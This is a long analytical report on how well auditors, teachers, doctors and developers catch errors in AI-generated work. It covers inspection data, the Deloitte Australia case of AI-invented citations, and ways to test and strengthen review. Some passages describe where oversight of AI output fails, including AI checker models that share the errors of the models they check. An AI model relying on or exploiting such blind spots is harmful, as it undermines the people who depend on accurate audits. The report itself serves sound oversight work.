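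The trial's better-known result applied only to managers whose organisations listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23 per cent of those in the initial survey. Among these managers, those who believed an AI employee had drafted the documents caught about 30 per cent of the errors, compared with 37 per cent for those who believed they had used an AI tool. The managers in the AI employee group were also much more likely to ask for another review, and they assigned more of the responsibility to the AI system and less to themselves. Wiles told HRD, a trade magazine, that people feel responsible for mistakes they make with a spreadsheet, but might start to blame the spreadsheet if they called it Steve (HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*).

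This part of the evidence is much weaker, because there were probably only about 60 such managers in each group and the comparison does not appear in the public part of the trial's registration. The researchers found that company size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not explain the pattern. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when they thought of the AI as an employee, but does not mention that this was true only of a subgroup. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* shows that the differences across the whole sample were not statistically significant.

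### Teachers and doctors

The teachers' grading experiment mentioned earlier suggests that the direction of an AI error matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts could revise a deliberately harsh or lenient score on a piece of student work, which they believed came from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, their revised marks were 22 per cent further from the correct mark if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a person had. When the score was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

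The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to the harsh AI seeming more capable and more responsible. If auditors reacted the same way, they would defer most to an AI tool that reported a problem. The experiments on bank loans and asset values suggest the opposite, since auditors in those experiments discounted AI-based evidence that challenged management. One difference is that a teacher can accept a harsh score without doing more work or arguing with a client.

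Doctors had trouble noticing when a diagnostic system malfunctioned, according to *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In one condition they had to make an independent assessment, which took longer but did not improve their oversight. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers will catch more errors if they form a view before seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers want it tested in more realistic settings.

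*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* offers more support for that idea, citing preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they make their own decision before seeing it. In the paper's own experiments, people used an AI prediction to help judge whether two photographs showed the same face, and they performed much worse when the prediction was wrong. But participants faced no consequences for mistakes, so they had little reason to challenge the AI.

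### When accountants override the software

Field data can show what accountants do in their normal work, without planted errors. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, researchers at Stanford and MIT, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies that used AI accounting software. The software gave a confidence score with its suggestions.

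According to CFO Dive, experienced accountants intervened more often than their junior colleagues when the score was low, and gained more from using the software. Less experienced accountants sometimes relied on a suggestion despite a low score, and sometimes used the AI too little. Stanford's business school says that junior staff were more likely to take the output at face value even when the software had marked it as uncertain.

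That is awkward for audit firms, which usually give the first review of an AI draft to a junior. It also affects designs like the FRC's hypothetical contract-scoring tool, which passes difficult cases to a person, because a warning is of little use to someone who does not know how to act on it.

The comparison is not an experiment, and senior accountants may have different clients and tasks. More importantly, overrides do not measure caught errors, because an accountant can override a correct suggestion or approve a wrong one. Reports of the study give no detection rate for either group. The accountants were also keeping companies' books, not auditing them, and had more reason than an auditor to know what each payment was for.

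How well an AI system signals doubt can affect how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76 per cent reliability required people to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, about a quarter less. The likeliest explanation is that the system needing less review was better at identifying its own errors. A firm that compared the two on accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

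### When output doubles

AI tools also give reviewers more to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to use AI to double output within a year. The average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of that rise to AI, and estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by nearly half.

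The company's pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

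Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug shortly after an AI-written change than to add a new feature. These results are evidence against the fear that quality collapses when people review less closely. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, and that the share of undone changes can stay low simply because there are many more changes.

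The total number of faults can also rise while their share stays the same or falls. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives, and better screening halves its error rate. The agency then approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before. An audit firm would be in the same position if it used AI to take on more audits with the same number of reviewers. Using AI to test far more contracts would be somewhat different, because the extra tests might find misstatements the firm would otherwise have missed.

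Code also gets checked in ways that audit work does not. Developers can run a program and test it automatically before anyone approves a change. If a fault still gets through, the program may crash or users may complain, and developers can often reverse the change the same day. If a workpaper misstates a refund clause and wrongly supports a company's revenue, the company has little reason to complain, and the mistake may be discovered only when a customer demands the money back, if ever. A low rate of corrected workpapers would therefore be much weaker evidence of quality than a low rate of reversed code changes.

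Even in software, people miss faults that have no obvious symptoms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent missed silent defects but felt confident. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who followed an agent's work through a detailed log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

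## What inspections and audit outcomes show

If reviewers often miss AI errors on live audits, some of those errors should eventually appear in inspection reports, corrected accounts or disciplinary cases. These are the main public signs of audit quality, but regulators did not design them to measure the effect of a single tool. The latest results also come mostly from audits done before generative AI was widely used in testing.

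### How regulators and researchers measure audit quality

A regulator's inspectors pick a finished audit, read part of the file and judge whether the team followed the standards. They record serious shortcomings as findings. The PCAOB's best-known category of finding is the Part I.A deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence.

An inspection finding does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), 18 of the 64 EY audits that inspectors reviewed in 2024 had Part I.A deficiencies. Only one of the 18 companies restated its accounts in connection with the inspection. The other companies' accounts may also have contained misstatements, but the PCAOB says it often cannot tell, because it sees only what the auditor kept and what the company published.

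Inspectors can also pass an audit that contains a serious error. They read only selected parts of the file, and a workpaper based on a misread contract can look complete. An inspector has to read the contract to find the mistake, as the senior should have done during review. The share of inspected audits with findings is also not an estimate of the share of all audits that are poor, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky.

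Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are closer to what investors care about. But they include only the misstatements that somebody discovers, sometimes years later. If an AI summary omits a lawsuit and the company later wins the case, probably nobody will reopen the accounts. The number of restatements can also rise because auditors have become better at finding old errors. A restatement does not prove that the auditor did poor work, because a good audit can miss a well-hidden fraud.

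Enforcement cases give the most detail about why an audit failed, because investigators can question the people involved. But there are few cases, they take years, and their number depends on the regulator's priorities. The FRC (2026) described new routes to resolving cases when it announced its latest enforcement review. These are designed to let it engage with firms earlier. If the number of formal cases now falls, the new routes may be the reason.

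### The latest inspection results

IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) provides the broadest figures, covering the six largest global audit networks across 52 jurisdictions. Inspectors reported at least one finding in 35 per cent of the audits of listed companies and similar organisations, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. The journalist Soyoung Ho (2026), in *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*, gives the count as 292 of 836 audits, so one percentage point is about eight audits.

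In the US, by contrast, the Big Four's combined rate of Part I.A deficiencies fell from 20 per cent in the 2024 inspections to 8 per cent in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026). Deloitte and EY had the lowest rates, at 5 per cent each, followed by PwC at 9 per cent and KPMG at 13 per cent. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent.

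The longer series below combines figures from IFIAR and Flook with the earlier US rates in Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

| Survey year or inspection cycle | IFIAR: audits with at least one finding | US: Big Four audits with Part I.A deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 12% |
| 2021 | 30% | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% | 26% |
| 2023 | 32% | 26% |
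| 2024 | 34% | 20% |
| 2025 | 35% | 8% |

The two columns conflict less than they seem to, because the international figure does not yet include the sharp US improvement. IFIAR's 2025 survey generally covers inspection reports issued in the year to June 2025, and the PCAOB did not publish its 2025 results until August 2026.

CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026), from the research group for large audit firms, reports that 79 per cent of the 116 UK audits the FRC inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Fewer audits were seriously deficient, but some weaknesses remained in areas that depend heavily on judgement.

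### Doubts about the US improvement

The drop from 20 to 8 per cent is too large to attribute to chance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a random fall that size at 1 in 14,000. Claude did the calculation, and the post's author checked it. If the trend of the previous years had continued, the rate would have been an estimated 14 or 17 per cent, depending on the starting year used for the trend.

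The post suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The report dates also looked odd. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. One explanation is that some firms persuaded the board or the Commission to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. The post admits that this is "one speculation on top of another", but finds it even harder to believe that four firms transformed their audits at once.

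The dates are weak evidence, and the improvement may have more ordinary explanations. EY told CFO Dive that its improvement was the direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. It had also standardised its audits, dropped unnecessary steps and spent more on training and pay. Bloomberg Government's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* adds that EY had dropped some audit clients and now does more than two-thirds of its work before a client's financial year ends. If the clients it dropped were the difficult ones, its results could improve even if its auditors got no better at their jobs.

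EY's inspection report shows that in both 2024 and 2025, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits they reviewed because of their risk. Of those 48, 17 were deficient in 2024 and three in 2025. Of the other 16, which inspectors mostly chose at random, one was deficient in 2024 and none in 2025. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the audits where inspectors' choices most affect the results, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. However, inspectors reviewed revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and 42 in 2025, and the number with revenue deficiencies fell from nine to one, so an obvious shift to easier subjects does not explain that drop. Either EY tested revenue much better or the PCAOB judged similar work less severely, and the published figures do not show which.

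### Why generative AI explains neither trend

Generative AI cannot have been the main cause of the US improvement, at least at EY. The 2025 inspections covered audits of financial years that generally ended in 2024. Richard Jackson, EY's technology chief for assurance in the Americas, told CFO Dive that the firm's investment had included "traditional AI" and that generative and agentic tools arrived only in 2026. The other three firms may have adopted them at a different pace, but most firms that spoke to the PCAOB in 2024 said they used generative AI mainly for administration and research.

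The same problem affects the international figure, because about 91 per cent of the results in IFIAR's survey concern audits with year-ends in 2023 or 2024. Some auditors may already have been using chatbots on their workpapers without recording it, which could have slightly improved or worsened the results. But an increase of eight audits with findings, in a sample that regulators did not choose to be representative, is weak evidence for any particular cause.

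Deficiency rates also moved a lot before these tools existed. The Big Four's US deficiency rate more than doubled between the 2020 and 2022 inspections, which mostly covered audits completed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A similar rise in a few years might look like the effect of AI agents, and a similar fall would probably be used to market them.

If the PCAOB keeps to its current timetable, it will inspect audits of 2026 accounts in 2027 and publish the results in 2028. Those results will also be hard to interpret. EY is already using its newer AI tools to check the quality and consistency of audit documentation. Inspectors judge an audit largely from its documentation, so a tool that finds gaps in the file could reduce the number of inspection findings even if auditors detect no more misstatements. Compliance would have improved, but investors might think audits had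 improved more than they had.

### An earlier link between AI and fewer restatements

There is some evidence that an older generation of AI improved audits. Research published in 2022 examined the 36 largest US accounting firms from 2010 to 2019. The researchers used more than 310,000 employee profiles to work out what share of each firm's staff had AI skills, such as machine learning, and compared that share with how often the firm's clients later restated their accounts.

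Audit firms that hired more AI specialists had fewer restatements. When the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between firms) over three years, the likelihood of a restatement fell by 5 per cent, and that of a material restatement by 1.4 per cent. The link was stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013. It came from the auditors' investment in AI, not from their clients' investment or from general software skills.

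This is better evidence than a change in an industry-wide average because it compares firms that invested at different rates. But it is not an experiment, and a firm that hires AI specialists may also be improving in other ways. Counting specialists also does not show which audits used their tools.

The larger problem is that the AI in the research was not generative. Audit partners interviewed for the research described AI that spotted anomalies, matched orders to invoices and assessed financial risk. Such a tool might flag 30 unusual payments out of 100,000 for an auditor to investigate. It could miss a suspicious payment, but it would not invent a contract clause or write a persuasive conclusion for a junior to approve. The data end about three years before ChatGPT was released, so the result supports the idea that software can improve audits but is not evidence of how well people review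 generated text.

Another of its findings may matter more for review. The same increase in AI workers was followed by an average fall in a firm's junior staff of 5.7 per cent after three years and 11.8 per cent after four. The numbers of managers and partners did not fall significantly. If generative tools have a similar effect, firms will have more AI drafts and fewer of the junior staff who now review them first.

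### What the firms have measured themselves

Audit firms could study the effects of their own tools long before those effects appear in public statistics. But the FRC's 2025 review found that none of the six largest UK firms formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality. One firm compared usage of certain key tools with targets, but usage targets reward teams for running the software regardless of what they do with the output.

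The firms told the FRC that they wanted to develop this kind of monitoring. They also said that a tool's use might come up in root cause analysis, where a firm investigates why an audit went wrong. Such analysis can identify a tool that contributed to a known failure, but it will not find errors in audits that nobody has questioned or show how often the tool helped.

The firms supplied this evidence in 2024, and some may well have started measuring since then. No public follow-up appears to show this, and the FRC has not yet reported on its planned review of how the largest firms monitor generative AI.

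### No public audit case so far

No regulator appears to have blamed an audit failure on generative AI output in a published inspection finding or enforcement case from 2025 or 2026. Regulators have discussed AI in audits more generally. BusinessToday's *SC urges audit firms to improve on managing workforce pressures* (2026) reports that several major firms in Malaysia have begun using AI tools for document analysis, compliance assessments and audit documentation, and that the country's audit regulator stressed the need to govern them properly.

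In an interview reported in Эксперт's *В Минфине рассказали об ошибках «чрезмерно доверившихся» нейросетям аудиторов*, Russian finance ministry official Leonid Shneidman described accounting advice that was far from reality and turned out to come from auditors who had trusted AI too much. He knew of no major scandal involving AI in an audit itself, but expected more mistakes.

The lack of public cases is only weakly reassuring, because an AI error could contribute to a finding without anyone outside the firm learning of it. An inspector who finds that a team tested revenue inadequately will normally describe the missing evidence. The audit file may not show whether a person or a language model misread the contract, and the published report is even less likely to. In the United States, the PCAOB also has to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential unless the firm fails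 to address them within 12 months. Those criticisms could include a serious weakness in how the firm reviews AI output.

IFIAR's survey groups findings about firms' technology with those about intellectual resources, such as audit manuals, and outside service providers. Nine per cent of the firms inspected had a finding in this category, and twenty per cent had one about engagement quality reviews. Neither figure isolates AI, but the second suggests that human review had substantial weaknesses even without it.

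### The Deloitte Australia report

The best-documented failure to review AI output at a large accounting firm occurred in consulting work. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the department's system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. The report cost A$440,000, according to *AI Slop Is Coming for the Workplace* (Thorbecke, 2025).

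On 22 August, a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found numerous errors in the report. DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* includes correspondence that lists some of them. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, but she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by another academic under the wrong title, apparently to support a point the article did not make.

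Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to a different use of AI, analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had at first apologised for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI. It also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, about a fifth of the price. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, reported in October that Deloitte would pay a partial refund.

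Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a second review, which corrected the citations and the summary of the court case. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that another version, with further corrections, replaced the corrected September 2025 version in February 2026. The notice does not describe these further corrections, so they may have been unrelated to AI.

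Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote in her letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). If so, the case is mainly evidence that a firm can deliver work that has not properly been through its review process, rather than proof that professional reviewers cannot spot invented references.

The work was consulting, so the case gives no failure rate for audits, but it illustrates why errors in audit work can be harder to catch. The department published the report, and an academic who knew the subject noticed that the sources were wrong. Outsiders do not normally see an audit firm's workpapers, so if the team missed an invented contract clause in one, a later reviewer or an inspector might be the only other person with a chance to notice it.

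### What data would isolate the effect

To find out whether AI tools and human review of their output make audits better or worse, researchers would need to link records that are now separate or missing. Firms would have to record which tool and model version they used for each audit procedure, and keep the AI draft with the final workpaper to show what reviewers changed. Inspectors would have to record their findings for each procedure, so that researchers could compare work done with the tool to similar work done without it.

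Even a list of the audits that used a tool may be hard to compile. The FRC found in 2025 that firms generally did not monitor whether teams used only approved and current tools, and relied on controls over what staff could install. Licence data can show that a team opened a tool, but not whether the team relied on its output to test revenue or only tried the tool out.

Reviewers' changes show only the errors they caught and, if someone checks the changes, how many correct passages they altered by mistake. Counting the errors they missed requires a second, independent check of a sample of the work, ideally by auditors who start from the original documents and have not seen the draft or the first reviewer's corrections.

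A simple comparison of audits with and without AI could also mislead. Some firms told the FRC that they may try new tools on lower-risk audits first. Those audits would probably have fewer findings whether or not the tool worked. Firms could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of several similar teams get a tool first and comparing them with the teams still waiting.

Measuring an AI tool's effect on audit quality from inspection findings alone would require a very large sample. Suppose 35 per cent of conventional audits have a finding and the tool reduces this to 30 per cent, a substantial improvement. Researchers would need about 1,400 inspected audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. IFIAR's whole international survey covered 836. Counting errors within workpapers is more practical because a single revenue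 test can contain hundreds of contract terms to check, although errors from the same company or tool are likely to resemble one another.

The parallel audits at KPMG and PwC could supply some of this evidence much sooner, because each produces two sets of work on the same company. The most useful results would be counts of the errors in the agents' drafts before anyone challenged them, the errors staff corrected, and the problems only one team found. KPMG has given examples of its agents doing better and worse than people, but no counts. The Irish Times reports that the FRC received only a high-level overview of the experiment. KPMG said that few companies yet have data clean enough for the agents to use, so the first results will probably come from audits that are easier than most.

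## Ways to make review more reliable

Audit firms can change how their staff review AI output without waiting for inspection results, but some of the possible changes have better evidence than others. Researchers have tested some on auditors, though without generative AI, and others only on the public, scientists or AI models. The rest are only recommendations.

| Change | What it mainly targets | Evidence |
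|---|---|---|
| Explaining how a tool works | Warnings that nobody follows up | Auditors |
| Telling reviewers a tool's known faults | Recurring errors | Recommendation only |
| Making output no harder to reject than to accept | Errors that reviewers let through | Auditors and online workers |
| Forming an independent judgement | Omissions and poor judgements | Auditors, doctors and others |
| Matching reviewers to the error type | Mechanical or conceptual errors | Auditors |
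| Linking statements to sources | Hallucinations and distortions | The public and scientists |
| Adding a second AI model | Errors the first model does not share | AI models |

### Explaining the tool and its faults

A reviewer who knows how a tool works has a better idea of where to look for errors. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a memo explaining an inherited test made auditors slightly more likely to pursue the test's warning. One of the researchers, Joe Brazel, advises firms to write such memos while developing a test, according to AlphaGalileo. Writing a memo takes the developers a few hours, so even a small benefit could justify it.

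The FRC also suggests telling staff about faults that a tool has shown in testing, but cites no experiment on whether this helps. The warning should probably be specific, such as "the tool missed 9 of 60 refund clauses, mostly in side letters" rather than "the tool can make mistakes", so that reviewers know where to look. However, reviewers may pay less attention to faults that are not on the list, and the list may become outdated when the model changes.

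General training is less likely to help much. A Swiss experiment, *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, found that auditors who knew about such biases were less prone to them, but the sample was small. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 peer reviewers for scientific journals found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors before training, and only slightly more after short training.

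### Making it no harder to reject an output

An AI draft is usually complete, so rejecting it takes more work than clicking to accept it. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, when online workers had to supply the right figure to reject a wrong one, they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, studied a similar problem with 111 staff auditors. Participants rated 19 risk factors for a company, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some received workpapers prefilled with last year's ratings and evidence, while others received blank ones and could look up last year's work in a separate file. Those with prefilled workpapers were worse at recognising which risks had changed.

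Bonner and Majors suggest that auditors may leave prefilled answers unchanged because they think the firm considers them acceptable, expect to regret a mistake less if they only left something unchanged, and want to save effort. They therefore told some participants that the firm's priority was to move each rating in the right direction, and explained why. With this message, auditors using prefilled workpapers did about as well as those using blank ones, and were no less accurate on risks that had not changed. Less specific messages had failed in earlier research.

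An AI draft resembles a workpaper prefilled with last year's ratings, although those ratings came from colleagues rather than software. A firm could leave the conclusion blank until the reviewer has checked the evidence, and provide a button that sends doubtful items to someone else to resolve. It could also tell reviewers which errors it most wants them to catch. These changes are cheap to introduce, but making it easier to reject items will probably produce more false alarms, each of which takes time to check.

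### Forming a judgement before seeing the output

An auditor who lists a company's risks before reading the AI tool's list can easily see what the tool left out. However, in an experiment described earlier, requiring doctors to make their own assessment did not make them better at noticing a faulty system, and an experiment with auditors also raises doubts about this approach.

In *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?*, Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020) compared auditors who made their own estimate before management tried to persuade them with auditors who made theirs afterwards. Only the second group became less susceptible to management's influence. The researchers attribute this to recency, the tendency to give more weight to whatever one considered last.

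If an AI draft has a similar influence, an auditor who judges first and reads the draft second could still shift their judgement towards it. This seems more likely with an estimate than with a list. An auditor who thinks a bank will lose £80 million on its loans may settle for £65 million after reading a draft estimate of £50 million. But if the auditor has written down "£8 million lawsuit", the lawsuit stays on the list even if the draft omits it.

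A firm could combine the two approaches by having auditors write down their own view, then read the draft, and then return to the source documents to settle any differences. This order is a reasonable guess that still needs testing. Because the process takes so much work, firms would probably use it only where a missed error could do serious damage.

### Matching reviewers to the error type

The workpaper experiments support having both a junior and a senior review the same draft, since they tend to catch different errors. The experiments do not support telling each reviewer to look for only one kind of error. The main drawback of having both review the draft is that it takes senior staff's time. Since faulty reasoning caused most of the failures in the bookkeeping test, firms might have to bring in experienced reviewers earlier than they do now.

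Software could take over some of the mechanical checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a case in which AI agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. An audit firm could have software recalculate every total and compare every copied figure with its source. Human reviewers would then have more time for the accounting questions, though the experiment on specialised reviewers is a reason to keep people responsible for the whole workpaper.

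### Links from statements to their sources

Linking each statement to its source passage lets reviewers check for hallucinations and distortions more quickly, but it does little to help them spot faulty reasoning and nothing to help them find omissions.

Links to sources help only if people open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 members of the public answer factual questions with help from an AI system. When the system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants answered correctly 22 per cent of the time without links and 32 per cent with them. But 189 participants never clicked on a link. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question, and still answered only 37 per cent correctly when the system was wrong. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and an auditor checking a contract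 term has an easier task.

In one experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When the system was wrong and gave an explanation but no links, participants answered correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The FRC recommends that tools explain their outputs so that auditors do not misinterpret them. This may well help, but the experiment suggests that explanations could also make wrong outputs more convincing.

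Links may also reassure people who do not check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), citations increased people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which examined 1,517 references in nine AI chat systems, concluded that designers often treat references as decoration instead of a means of checking.

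Links that work in both directions could help reviewers find omissions. The University of Hamburg describes an audit tool that connects passages in a company's management report with the disclosures the law requires, so a requirement without a matching passage may point to a gap. The researchers surveyed auditors' opinions but did not measure how many errors the auditors found. A tool that summarises board minutes could similarly highlight every paragraph that the summary does not cite. This would highlight the lawsuit, though probably along with dozens of paragraphs about routine matters.

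Reviewers also benefit from well-organised records of how a tool reached its conclusions. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents an AI system for scientific research, tested this by altering 25 of 50 claims in the system's reports. An AI checker scored 0.965 at identifying the altered claims when it had access to the research records and 0.268 when it had only the report, where 1 means finding all of them without false alarms. The same checker did worse with two other systems' records, partly because the relevant evidence was scattered or hard to distinguish from other results.

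In a second test, people had an hour to find planted errors in a research paper. Those who could question an AI assistant with access to the records found 3.5 errors on average, while those who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. Each group had only four people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. An audit firm's costs would come from building a tool that keeps such records and from storing them.

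### Review by a second AI model

A second model can check every output quickly, but it helps only if its errors differ from the first model's. That difference matters more than the second model's overall accuracy. Suppose one model misreads 40 of 1,000 contract terms. A second, equally accurate model reads the same contracts, and an auditor checks every term on which the two disagree. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will misread only one or two of those 40 terms, and the auditor will find nearly all the errors. If it makes 30 of the same mistakes, the auditor will find only the other 10.

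Large language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

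Two papers from 2026 suggest that different models still tend to make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

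At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. An audit firm would therefore do better to investigate disagreements between the models than to take a vote. But 15 models would produce so many disagreements that people might end up checking most of the difficult items anyway.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested review more directly by planting 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by an OpenAI model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the OpenAI model, so the improvement may have come from the OpenAI model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also did not check the automated scoring by hand, which limits the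 test.

Most of the reviewers' flags in Song's experiment did not match a planted error. Some may have identified real faults that already existed, but a person would still have had to check them. In about 7 per cent of the false alarms from models other than Claude, the reviewing model flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because it was missing from the model's training data. An older model might similarly flag a correct reference to a new accounting standard as an error.

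Reliable review depends heavily on choosing a capable reviewer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best AI systems found 82 to 84 per cent of one broad category of errors planted in scientific papers, while two specialised open-weight systems found less than 3 per cent of all planted errors.

### Measuring review with planted errors

A firm can test its reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts and counting how many they catch. Accounting researchers have used this method on auditors for decades, and medical researchers have used it on journal reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites one trial in which 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

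Suppose an audit firm plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 30. Their estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, but with only 40 errors the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 86 per cent.

The firm can then estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they also flagged 12 real errors in the same drafts, and caught real errors at the same 75 per cent rate, the drafts contained about 16 real errors:

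**12 ÷ 0.75 = 16**

The reviewers therefore missed about four. They would have missed eight if the true detection rate were 60 per cent, and two if it were 86 per cent.

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers caught 75 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, they would have missed 12 real errors, three times the firm's estimate. The firm should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes its tools have actually made. It should also delete some important facts from summaries, since a test with only wrong figures and invented clauses would not show how well reviewers spot omissions.

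The experiment by Beck and colleagues showed that an average can hide large differences between types of error. A firm that spread its 40 errors evenly over the FRC's five types would have eight of each. Catching six of eight is also a rate of 75 per cent, but the interval runs from about 41 to 93 per cent, so the firm would have to combine results from many teams. The firm should also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

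A planted error could end up in a real audit. Using copies of drafts from finished audits avoids this, but reviewers may realise they are being tested and take more care than usual. Planting errors in current work is more realistic, but someone outside the team must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the team relies on the draft. Regular tests might also improve review by making errors seem less rare, as extra cancerous images may have done in the field experiment described earlier.

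### Re-performing a random sample

A firm can test its reviewers by planting errors in AI outputs and counting how many they catch. To estimate how many errors remain after review, it can have experienced auditors independently redo a random sample of the finished work from the original documents.

If reviewers redo 300 randomly drawn outputs and find no errors, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This is because, if 1 per cent of all outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300).

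That is useful for common errors, but much less so for rare, serious ones. If one output in 1,000 contained a serious error, a sample of 300 would include none of these errors about 74 per cent of the time, yet a firm with 100,000 outputs would have about 100 of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, the firm would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours instead of 100. Checking a larger share of the biggest or riskiest contracts would be a better use of the time, as long as the firm adjusted for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall rate.

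The firm should also sample whole contracts, including any that the tool rated too low-risk for an auditor to open, because a sample of only the terms that the tool extracted cannot reveal a refund clause that it missed. One faulty prompt can cause the same error throughout a company's contracts, so 300 outputs from three companies provide weaker evidence than 300 from a hundred companies.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an automated system for combining the results of published research. An AI agent rechecked the figures that the system had extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if the agent caught every error, finding none in 30 papers rules out only the possibility that more than about 10 per cent of papers contain errors. An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

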